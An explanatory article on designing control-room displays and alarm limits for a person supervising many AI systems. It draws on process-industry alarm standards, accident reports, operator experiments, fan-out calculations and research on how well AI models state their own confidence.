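# Operator Displays for Monitoring Many AI Trust and Reliability Indicators

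## What operators watch, and what an alarm is

An operator display is the set of screens from which a person supervises machines that mostly run themselves. For decades, refineries and power stations have used such displays to show the state of the plant, such as pressures, temperatures and valve positions. Where AI systems do part of the work, the operator is the person who watches them and can intervene, and the display must also show how far the operator can rely on each system or on a particular output. A displayed measure of this is called an indicator. One system may have half a dozen indicators and one operator may have many systems, so somebody has to decide which indicators to show and which few justify interrupting the operator.

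### The operator's job

One or two people in a central control room often run an entire highly automated process plant, in shifts of up to 12 hours, according to *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response* by the consultancy Human Reliability. They cannot see every measurement at once, so they rely on alarms to know where to look. Some control rooms have also begun to use AI as an adviser. At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery, an assistant built by the control-system supplier Honeywell monitors the delayed coking unit, which turns heavy oil residue into lighter products and solid coke. Honeywell (2025) reported that in a first pilot the assistant forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies*, in the trade magazine Control Global, adds that the events were dips in steam pressure and that the target was 10 to 15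 minutes' warning. These are a vendor's preliminary results, but they show how the operator's job is changing to include judging the assistant's forecasts as well as the plant.

Drone pilots have moved further from hands-on control. In September 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration allowed the Las Vegas police to have a single pilot oversee up to four aircraft at once, according to Skydio, which makes the aircraft, and 12 more agencies later received similar approval. On inspection and security flights, the pilot supervises progress while the aircraft fly their own routes (DroneXL, 2026). At the delivery company Wing, pilots oversee many simultaneous flights across a whole service area, while the system runs its own health checks and flags problems. This saves pilots a great deal of attention, but they may never learn of a problem the health checks miss.

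A hospital that runs several diagnostic models needs someone in a similar position. Each model analyzes a different kind of scan or test and can deteriorate independently, and the person responsible cannot recheck every case.

### Reliability, trust and reliance

Reliability, trust and reliance are easily confused. Reliability is how often the AI system's outputs are right, and under what conditions. Trust is the operator's attitude towards the system. Reliance is acting on its outputs or leaving it to work unchecked.

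The standard account of how trust and reliance connect is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In Lee and See's model, information and experience form beliefs about the automation, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator can trust a system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do. A display therefore affects reliance only indirectly, by changing what the operator believes, and a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching what operators do. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman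 (1993), who had measured people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people high in complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. This is one condition in one experiment, but the difference is the opposite of what most people would guess.

Lee and See use two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997) for the ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is relying on automation when that reliance is unwarranted, usually because the person has unknowingly violated one of the automation's assumptions. In Lee and See's example, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills refused to work with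 automated controllers. Misuse and disuse are two ends of a range, since an operator can also check one output in ten or rely on a system only for routine cases.

Appropriate trust matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, which may lead to misuse, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them, which may lead to disuse. They call the match itself "calibration", but AI engineers use that word for whether an AI system's stated confidence agrees with how often it is right, so "appropriate trust" is the safer phrase in a control room where both meanings are in use.

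When one person supervises many systems, it isn't enough for trust to roughly match capability on average, and Lee and See add two other properties. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If one system is right 70% of the time and another 99%, and the operator trusts them almost equally, resolution is low even if average trust is about right. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the automation or a particular moment. With high specificity, an operator who learns that one model has failed this morning becomes wary of that model for the time being and keeps using the rest.

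Much of this theory predates systems that converse or act like colleagues. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, revise it for such systems but keep its central idea, that belief should match actual trustworthiness. They also write that people commonly assume a machine is perfect before they see it perform, and that their trust typically drops quickly once they see it make mistakes. An operator could therefore overtrust a new system in its first weeks and distrust it after its first visible error, even though its reliability had not changed. One argument for indicators is that they can give operators a track record from the first day.

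### A displayed value, an alert and an alarm

Most indicators should simply be displayed, so the operator can look at them or ignore them. Suppose a model's recent accuracy is 94%. If it slips to 91% over a week, someone should find out why, perhaps before the next shift. A notice of that drop is an alert, which calls for awareness or later action. If accuracy falls to 60% within an hour while the model is still releasing results, the operator has to stop the model or send its cases to human reviewers now. A signal that interrupts the operator because a timely response is necessary is an alarm.

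Alerts and alarms differ in what the operator has to do and by when, and their colour and loudness follow from that. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies the same standard to process plants. It wants every alarm to be useful and relevant and to have a defined response, with alarm levels that leave operators enough time to carry out that response before the situation gets worse. (The full set of tests for a justified alarm belongs to the design stage, when the limits are set.) By this standard, a Port Arthur forecast of a pressure dip is an alert if the operator can deal with it when convenient, and an alarm if the operator has only those 12 minutes to respond.

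Interruptions take a lot of effort to handle because responding involves several steps. Human Reliability lists these as noticing the signal, diagnosing its cause and location, choosing a response and carrying it out. Diagnosis can be harder with an AI indicator than with a pressure gauge. High pressure in a vessel is itself the problem, but a fall in a model's confidence might come from a broken sensor, an unusual batch of cases or a fault in the model, and each needs a different response.

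### What two accidents taught about alarms

The process industries learned to limit alarms after installing too many. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling and partly melted. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that over 100 alarms went off in its early stages, and that the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones and pick out the important ones. Burns and Roe, which designed the plant, had recognised the danger of too many alarms at the design stage but never resolved it. The firm also hadn't systematically evaluated how well the control room would work in a serious accident.

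A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that even in normal operation, there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. An alarm that stays lit all day no longer interrupts anyone. It has become a displayed value, and a harmful one, because it makes new alarms harder to spot. Inspectors also found many control room instruments out of calibration, so the operators had reason to doubt even the readings they could find.

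The accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, happened 15 years later and developed more slowly. On the morning of 24 July 1994 an electrical storm upset several units, and lightning started a fire. Staff shut down most of the affected plant but kept the catalytic cracking unit running. Liquid hydrocarbon kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve had closed. It filled the vessel and passed through the relief system into flare pipework that was not built to take it. About five hours after the upset began, a pipe failed, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon escaped, and the cloud exploded. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. The control panel graphics gave no proper overview of the process. Staff faced what HSE elsewhere calls a "barrage of alarms" for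 the whole five hours, and the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

Alarms alone did not cause either accident. HSE also blames poor maintenance, an unassessed modification to the plant and the attempt to keep a unit running when it should have been shut down. Human Reliability warns against treating the average alarm rate as the whole problem, since the Milford Haven investigation also identified poor prioritisation. A shorter alarm list would not have corrected the false valve reading. That failure may be the most instructive one for designers of AI indicator displays, because an indicator can be wrong about what it is meant to report.

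Technology had meanwhile made the problem worse. On the old hard-wired panels, each new alarm took up board space and wiring, so engineers often had to remove one to add another (though the panels at Three Mile Island still had many). Computerised control systems, which spread from the 1980s, removed that limit. An engineer could add an alarm by typing in a location and a value, and some installers set alarms at 20% and 80% of every variable's range out of habit. In 1990 users of these systems formed a task force, led by Honeywell, which grew into a research consortium on abnormal situations in plants. The consortium contributed to EEMUA 191, the alarm guide of a British-based association of equipment users. The International Society of Automation published a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, and the international standard IEC 62682 covers the same subject. AI indicators are software from the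 start, so adding an alarm takes too little effort to discourage anyone from doing it.

### Counting right and wrong responses

Appropriate trust concerns a system's general record. An operator who correctly believes that a model is right 80% of the time still has to work out which outputs are wrong. Researchers use signal detection theory to measure how well people do this, sorting each decision into one of four outcomes.

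In an invented case, two hospital operators each review the same 200 outputs of a diagnostic model, of which 40 are wrong and 160 are right. Each operator can accept an output or flag it for a second look.

| Operator and decision | Output wrong (40) | Output right (160) |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 28 hits | 16 false alarms |
| A accepts | 12 misses | 144 correct rejections |
| B flags | 36 hits | 48 false alarms |
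| B accepts | 4 misses | 112 correct rejections |

Operator A has a hit rate of 28/40, or 0.70, and a false-alarm rate of 16/160, or 0.10. The theory assumes that each output gives the operator some impression of wrongness, which varies from case to case along a bell curve. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two curves overlap, and the operator flags whatever exceeds some personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

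d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Operator A's d′ is therefore 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8, and A's c is about +0.38. A d′ of zero would mean A was guessing. The positive c means A leans towards accepting the model's output.

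Operator B, with rates of 0.90 and 0.30, has the same d′ as A and a c of −0.38. B is no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but is more willing to flag outputs. Accuracy alone does not show that the two are equally good at telling them apart, because A decides correctly in 86% of cases and B in 74%. An operator who accepted every output without looking would score 80%, higher than B. Whether flagging more often is worse depends on the stakes, since B lets through 8 fewer wrong results than A but makes 32 more unnecessary checks.

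The sign of c depends on what the experimenter counts as the signal. If a "hit" means agreeing with the model when it is right, the same decisions by Operator A give the same d′ but a c of −0.38, and a negative c now means leaning towards agreement.

The same four outcomes apply to an alarm, with a real fault as the signal. A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing is wrong, and a miss is a real fault that raises no alarm. Moving the alarm's limit reduces one but increases the other, as with Operators A and B, and only a better indicator reduces both. The five forecasts at Port Arthur are at best five hits, and hits alone are not enough to judge a forecaster. We would also need to know how many dips it missed and how many of its warnings were false alarms, where no dip would have followed even if operators had done nothing. False alarms are hard to count when operators act on the warnings,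 because a dip they prevented looks the same as one that was never coming.

### An invented example: 20 systems, one operator

Suppose, as an invented example, that one operator works a 12-hour shift and supervises 20 AI systems. Each system has six indicators:

- output confidence, the system's own estimate of the probability that a given output is correct
- calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and the share of outputs that prove correct
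- input drift, a change over time in the inputs the system receives
- the share of inputs outside the expected range
- recent accuracy
- the rate at which humans override the system

That makes 120 indicators, each checked every 10 minutes, or 8,640 checks in a shift. Someone doing them by eye would have five seconds for each, without a break. Software therefore has to do the checking, and the designer must decide when it may alert the operator. The six figures also differ in what they measure. The override rate, for example, measures how much people rely on a system. It can rise because the system has got worse, or because operators have stopped trusting a system that hasn't changed.

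Designers first work out how many alarms and systems one operator can handle. Within that capacity, they choose the indicators and review each possible alarm to decide whether it is justified, what response it needs and what priority it has. Engineers call this review alarm rationalisation. After setting the alarm limits, designers lay out the screen, plan for alarm floods (when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them), and test the design with real operators.

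## How many alarms and AI systems one operator can handle

Process engineers measure an operator's alarm load by counting the new alarms that arrive in ten minutes. EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 set almost the same limits for it. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide for existing plants, brings them together in a table that includes these measures:

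| Measure, per operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in steady operation | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |

### The published limits and where they come from

The average alarm rate can hide the worst hours, so it needs to be shown with the peak rate. VanCamp (2016), in *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, gives the example of an operator who received an average of 16.5 alarms an hour, somewhat above the 12 that the standards treat as the most a person can manage over the long term. The rate was a manageable 7.9 an hour outside alarm floods but 100.7 during them.

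EEMUA defines an alarm flood as starting with a ten-minute period that has more than ten new alarms and lasting until a ten-minute period has fewer than five. If four successive periods have 14, 8, 6 and 3 new alarms, the flood lasts 30 minutes, although only the first period had more than ten. VanCamp considers it equally acceptable to count only the periods with more than ten, which would make the same flood ten minutes long. A figure for "time in flood" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

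In the invented example, a 12-hour shift has 72 ten-minute periods, so the target average allows about 72 alarms, or 3.6 from each of the 20 AI systems. The software makes 8,640 checks per shift, so only about one in 120 can raise an alarm. Each indicator can therefore interrupt the operator about once every 20 hours. The flood target is just as strict, since one ten-minute flood per shift takes up 1.4% of the time.

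These measures have changed little since EEMUA first published them in 1999. ISA updated its standard in 2016 and has since begun a third revision. The second edition of IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), made minor technical changes to follow ISA's. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024), still has separate tables for the long-term average and for major upsets, and it classifies alarm systems as overloaded, reactive, stable or robust. The IChemE Safety Centre took its figures from EEMUA's third edition and ISA's 2016 standard, so a site that has to show compliance should check its targets against the newer text.

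Performance can be calculated differently even when the limits stay the same. Nicolson (2014), in *EEMUA 191*, explains that the third edition separated steady operation from upsets. It judges upsets by the monthly average of each day's busiest ten minutes. It also replaced five performance levels with four, so a plant's rating could change even if its alarms didn't.

VanCamp, who works for a control-system vendor and votes on the ISA-18.2 committee, writes that the limits rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that took part in the committees. He calls for more human factors research to validate them. The IChemE Safety Centre adds that its targets suit large process plants with a central control room, and that other industries may need to adjust them. AI monitoring is a different industry, so the targets may need adjusting there too.

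Some later support for the peak limit comes from an analysis that Reising and two other colleagues published in 2004, described in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005). They coded video recordings of operators handling upsets in realistic simulator training, noting what the operators did, how often and for how long, and estimated that a response takes about 49 seconds. Earlier researchers on mental workload had advised against keeping people busy for more than 80% of the available time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives 61 seconds, or roughly one alarm a minute, which matches EEMUA's limit of ten in ten minutes. This model, based on observation, came five years after EEMUA chose the number, so it is better evidence that ten is reasonable than that eleven is too many.

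### What 37 consoles achieved

Reising and Montgomery mainly examined whether real plants could meet the limits. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, the industry group that grew out of the 1990 task force, collected 90 months' worth of data from 37 operator consoles at its members' refineries and chemical plants, mostly in North America. Each console covered the part of a plant that one person normally runs.

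The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, with a median of 1.77. About a third met the target of less than one, and roughly a quarter had between one and two. HSE's earlier survey had found an average of about five. Peak rates were much higher. Only two consoles stayed at or below 20 alarms in every ten-minute period, and even those sometimes exceeded ten. The other 35 all had periods with 31 to 50 alarms, and 24 of them had at least one period with more than 100, a level at which EEMUA expects operators to abandon the alarm system.

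The averages could be too high or too low. They include upsets as well as steady running, which raises them. But the companies had data more readily available for their better consoles, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. The survey also didn't record when upsets happened, and the two best consoles each supplied only one month of data, so they may have had a quiet month.

The consortium also used a regression to look for what distinguished the quieter consoles. Alarm rates were lower where engineers had reviewed more of the console's alarms, where the control system was more sophisticated, and where staff more often tracked the ten most frequent alarms. These and two other factors explained only about half of the variation. At one site, the average alarm rate fell by about a third after an alarm review, even though the number of configured alarms rose by nearly 20%. Staff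 then worked on the most frequent alarms every month, and by the third year the rate was about 6% of what it had been. So 120 indicators need not overload an operator, as long as few of them go off without good reason.

### Two experiments on alarm rates

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors in Dayton, Ohio, wanted to know whether the published limits were right. It commissioned Louisiana State University to run experiments. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, written by one of the Center's leading figures and one of the university's researchers, describes two of them. (The article credits the 31-to-50 peak figure to HSE, but it comes from the consortium's survey.)

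In the first experiment in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control* (2010), engineering and construction management students handled alarms on a pipeline simulator at rates of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 per ten minutes. Each student worked through ten scenarios, five with alarms listed in order of arrival and coloured by priority, and five with alarms grouped by priority.

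Response times did not differ between rates of up to ten alarms in ten minutes. At 20 alarms they rose by a statistically significant amount, though less with the grouped list. At that rate the students also began answering high-priority alarms faster by neglecting low-priority ones. A 2015 journal article under the same title recommends a maximum of one alarm a minute and a list grouped by priority. This limit is cautious, since it equals the highest rate at which the students showed no slowing. We can't tell from the experiment where between 10 and 20 alarms the slowing starts.

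Students working in ten-minute sessions don't represent a control room crew well, and a third of the alarms in the first experiment were high-priority, far more than a well-run plant would have. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp, 2011) reports a second experiment that corrected these faults. It tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in hour-long scenarios with 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms per ten minutes, and only 5% of the alarms were high-priority.

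The professionals handled far more alarms than the guidelines allow. They took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. Buddaraju (2011), in a thesis of the same title, reports a significant difference in response time between 25 and 30 alarms. At 30, alarms began to queue because the operators needed longer to assess each new one. They responded just as quickly to high- and medium-priority alarms but let the low-priority ones wait.

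The arithmetic shows why a queue had to form:

15 alarms × 19 seconds = 285 seconds, or just under 5 minutes of work in every ten

30 alarms × 26 seconds = 780 seconds, or 13 minutes of work in every ten

At the higher rate, an operator who tried to answer every alarm would fall three minutes behind every ten minutes. After an hour the backlog would be 18 minutes of work, or about 40 alarms. This assumes that operators spent all 26 seconds working on the alarm. If the alarm spent some of that time waiting its turn, the true workload was lower, but the operators had still reached their limit, because alarms were queuing.

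Grouping by priority helped the professionals less. About 80% of them preferred the grouped list, and their average times were better with it, but Buddaraju found no statistically significant difference. This may be because they were professionals or, as Chemical Processing suggests, because they had fewer important alarms to find. At 30 alarms per ten minutes, with 5% high-priority, they had one or two to find, whereas the students had three or four even at ten alarms per ten minutes. Grouping may only help when many urgent alarms arrive together. A later thesis from the same university, *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response* (Datta, 2014), compared three lists with 31 participants and found that response times were shortest with a revised version of the grouped list. On balance the evidence favours grouping, though the size of the benefit is unknown.

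The professionals also took part of the students' test. The two groups performed about the same at 10 alarms in 10 minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20. A new operator who seems competent on quiet shifts may therefore struggle during an upset, and a supervisor can't tell this from the quiet shifts alone.

### Why 30 is a ceiling and not a target

The participants had nothing to do but answer alarms, because the researchers wanted to find the upper limit of what a person can do. In a real control room, the operator also monitors the plant, adjusts it, talks to field staff and fills in records, and a shift is much longer than an hour. The results therefore don't show that the guidelines are three times too strict.

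The three estimates of how long an alarm takes to handle differ because they cover different amounts of work. The Louisiana professionals needed 19 to 26 seconds in a simulation, and operators in realistic training for plant upsets needed about 49 seconds. The IChemE Safety Centre justifies the target of one alarm per ten minutes by assuming that an operator needs ten minutes on average to evaluate the situation, correct it and watch the reading recover before being ready for the next alarm. Someone designing for AI systems therefore has to decide which kind of response to plan for.

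AI alarms probably belong nearer the slow end. When a model's confidence drops, the operator may have to open a sample of recent cases and check the incoming data before knowing what to do. Suppose that takes three minutes. An operator who keeps 20% of the time free has eight minutes in every ten for alarms, enough to handle two. The three-minute figure is invented, but a designer can replace it by timing operators on a few realistic faults, and so find the limit before the system goes into service.

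### From alarms to systems

A limit on the alarm rate caps how often a person is interrupted, but it doesn't directly determine how many systems that person can supervise, because a system may need attention without raising an alarm. Robotics researchers have worked on this problem since the early 2000s, when Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University developed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can control at once.

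Fan-out depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working properly again. If all the robots are alike, then:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each system can run alone for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. After dealing with one system, the operator has time to deal with ten others before the first needs attention again, so one operator can handle 11 systems.

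The formula gives a maximum that nobody should plan to reach. Eleven two-minute visits fill the whole 22-minute cycle, leaving the operator no time for breaks or phone calls. If we apply the 80% workload limit from the alarm research, the maximum falls to eight.

Switching between systems also takes time, because the operator has to remember what the next system does, see what has changed and work out what is wrong. If that adds 30 seconds to each visit, the formula gives nine systems instead of 11, or seven with the 80% limit.

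Waiting does further damage when two systems need help at the same time. One has to wait while its performance gets worse, and a system left too long may need a longer visit, which delays the next one. The formula also assumes that systems go wrong independently. Twenty AI systems that share a data feed could all fail together, and at two minutes each, the last would wait 38 minutes for attention.

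Lapses of attention may matter most, since an operator can't help a system before noticing that it needs help. In 2008 Mary Cummings and P. J. Mitchell added these delays to the fan-out calculation, using a simulation of one person supervising several drones. The predicted number of drones fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators took time to notice that a drone needed attention. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, such lapses cut the number by 36%. As a rough illustration, the same reductions would cut our 11 systems to between three and seven. US regulators allowed each Las Vegas police pilot four aircraft, which is within that range, though they may not have used such a calculation.

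These studies concerned robots and drones, and both times in the formula are harder to measure for AI systems. A stalled robot is easy to recognise, whereas a diagnostic model can produce wrong answers at its usual speed and in its usual format. Its neglect time depends on how soon a fault would do harm, which designers can only estimate by checking outputs against the truth. Interaction time varies widely, since restarting a model might take a minute and deciding whether to trust its last hundred results might take an hour. The formula is still useful for AI, mainly for ruling out staffing plans that could never work.

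In the invented example, one operator making two-minute visits could cover 20 systems only if each ran unattended for at least 38 minutes, or 48 minutes with the 80% limit. Even at 48 minutes, the operator would make four visits every ten minutes. If an alarm triggered every visit, that would be four times the target alarm rate. To meet the target, each system could trigger an alarm no more than once every 200 minutes on average. The alarm target is much stricter than the fan-out formula, and it's safer to plan by because it leaves the operator time for other work.

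### Attention over a long, quiet shift

An operator can also have too little to do. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied why wartime radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In his classic experiments, published in 1948, people watched a clock-like pointer for two hours and pressed a key when they saw one of its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in the second, after which the miss rate roughly levelled off. Watching a pointer is duller than running a control room, so these percentages don't apply there, but later researchers have found the same kind of decline in many monitoring tasks.

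*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings et al., 2013) reports an experiment closer to the job of monitoring many AI systems. Participants supervised a group of simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time, but this did not always ruin their performance. The second-best participant scored only 1% below the best despite being distracted for nearly a third of the session, because he kept switching his attention back to the screen.

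At the target alarm rate, an operator's shift would be about as busy as the busiest condition in that experiment, which had one input every ten minutes. A well-designed alarm system could therefore create the conditions in which people's minds wander, and a 12-hour shift is three times as long as the experiment. Having the software monitor continuously and giving the operator a regular round of brief checks makes more sense than adding alarms to keep the operator awake, since most of the added alarms would have no purpose. In the invented example, a 30-second look at each of the 20 systems once an hour would take ten minutes and give the operator a chance to catch faults that the alarms had missed.

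## Choosing the indicators and knowing what each can show

An operator who can handle about one alarm every ten minutes needs indicators whose changes are informative. In the invented example, the software computes output confidence, input drift and the share of inputs outside the expected range from each AI system's inputs and outputs, so these figures can be only minutes old. It can compute calibration error and recent accuracy only after the correct answers are available, because both compare outputs with those answers. The override rate depends on what people do with the outputs. Any of the six indicators can look normal while the AI system is failing.

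### Output confidence

A classifier, such as a model that looks for bleeding in brain scans, computes a raw score for each possible answer and converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. The largest proportion is its confidence in the answer it gives. Language models assign probabilities to the words they produce, which can serve the same purpose, but suppliers of commercial models often don't give customers access to them. Customers without access have to ask the model how confident it is, and it writes a percentage in its reply. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper that argues for a different kind of model, objects that this percentage is just more generated text, and that a language model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often it is right.

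Confidence comes with every output, so it is the fastest of the six indicators. For a whole system, a display might show the average confidence over the last ten minutes. A drop in the average can reveal a broken sensor or a run of unusual cases. But the average can hide a few low-confidence outputs. If 95 outputs have a confidence of 95% and five have 40%, the average is still 92%. Counting the outputs below a chosen confidence level would reveal the five.

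Neither figure helps when the system gives a wrong answer with high confidence. If a scanner fault blurs away small bleeds, the scan may look healthy, and the model may classify it as healthy with high confidence.

### Calibration error

To find out whether confidence can be taken literally, engineers compare it with results. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). They sort outputs into groups, called bins, by stated confidence. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the share of outputs that were right, and then average the gaps, giving more weight to larger bins:

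ECE = sum over bins of (outputs in bin ÷ all outputs) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model states 90% confidence for 100 outputs, of which 80 are right, and 60% for another 100, of which 60 are right. Then:

ECE = (100/200) × |0.80 − 0.90| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05

ECE uses absolute differences, so a value of 0.05 doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Here it is overconfident, and only in the upper bin.

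The choice of bins can change the result. If 70 of the outputs stated at 60% had been right, both bins would have a gap of 0.10 and the ECE would be 0.10. With all 200 outputs in a single bin, average confidence and the share right would both be 75%, so the ECE would be zero. Small bins can instead show error where there is none. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten outputs at 90% will get exactly nine of them right only 39% of the time, so its measured error will usually be above zero.

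A low ECE also doesn't mean that confidence helps the operator find errors. A model that states 80% for every output and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same whether an output is right or wrong. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It needs no bins, and it improves when a model gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

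Calibration error can look normal for days after a fault because engineers have to wait for the correct answers before they can calculate it. It needs more of those answers than plain accuracy does, since each confidence bin must have enough cases of its own.

### Evidence on language models' stated confidence

Language models have mostly been overconfident, by amounts that vary with the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. In one set, they guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, then stated the probability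 that the guess was close. On average, they stated a 34% probability of being within a year, when the true probability was under 10%.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering were better calibrated than comparable models without such reasoning in 33 of 36 settings. But *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models' stated confidence was still generally untrustworthy on problems where their accuracy was low. A model can be better calibrated than its predecessor and still be overconfident on the hardest cases, where a warning would help an operator most.

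Newer models are not reliably better at stating their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test. A supplier's upgrade could therefore make a confidence display less reliable without visibly changing the screen.

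Small models can be even worse at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, gave close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. An indicator based on such a model would almost always show normal. Confident wording isn't a safe substitute for a number either. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that about 15% of the strongly worded answers from GPT-4o, an older model, were wrong.

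Some of the largest gaps between predicted and actual success come from AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Asking the agent to look for bugs in its work produced the best calibration, so the confidence figure on the display depends partly on how engineers phrase the request.

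A model's stated confidence can help an operator decide what to check first, even when the percentage is too inflated to take literally. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed unsolved geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that the researchers judged valid, it predicted an average success rate of 61.7% and achieved 10.3%. Yet a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70. This evidence is limited, because unsolved mathematics is an extreme test and nine successes are few.

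Engineers can correct consistent overconfidence with temperature scaling, a common method that divides all of a model's raw scores by a constant chosen on cases with known answers. This lowers the stated confidence without changing the model's answers. Researchers are also training models to state their confidence more accurately. *CALIBER* (2026) trained a model to estimate its chance of success before reasoning and again after answering, which cut calibration error on one mathematics test by 52.5% compared with the best method that asked for only one estimate. Such corrections are least dependable when the incoming cases change, so a site has to measure calibration on its own cases, and again after every model update.

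### Input drift and inputs outside the expected range

Drift can be a change in the inputs an AI system receives or a change in how they relate to the right answer. The input drift indicator measures only the first. A common statistic for it is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how inputs are spread across groups now with how they were spread in a reference period:

PSI = sum over groups of (share now − share before) × ln(share now ÷ share before)

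Suppose, as an invented case, that scanner A used to supply 50% of a hospital's brain scans, scanner B 30% and scanner C 20%. This month the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Then:

PSI = (0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30/0.50) + 0 + (0.40 − 0.20) × ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.10 + 0.14 = 0.24

An unchanged mix would give zero. By a convention that began in credit scoring, 0.24 is just short of a large shift.

The PSI is 0.24 whether or not the shift affects accuracy. If the model is right on 95% of scans from every scanner, its accuracy stays at 95% however the mix changes. If it is right on only 80% of the scans from C and 95% of the rest, overall accuracy falls from 92% to 89%.

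Accuracy can also fall with no input drift. Suppose the hospital starts to treat tiny bleeds that its doctors used to disregard, and so counts them as positive findings. The scans look the same and the PSI stays at zero, but a model that learned to ignore those bleeds is now wrong more often. The PSI also does not detect changes in how inputs combine. The average age of patients and the mix of scanners might both stay the same while the oldest patients all move to the worst scanner.

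Engineers can compute drift without knowing the correct answers, but they need many inputs. When inputs are sorted into ten groups and only 100 recent ones are available, chance alone produces an average population stability index (PSI) of about 0.09 even if nothing has changed. A model that reads a few scans an hour may need days to collect enough for a useful comparison, and recalculating the PSI every ten minutes won't make it more current.

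The share of inputs outside the expected range responds faster. Engineers record the range of values in the model's training data, or the range its supplier approved, and the software counts the recent inputs that fall outside it. A temperature of 900 degrees, a missing field or a child's scan sent to a model for adults shows up immediately. The indicator is good at catching broken sensors, wrong units and cases sent to the wrong system.

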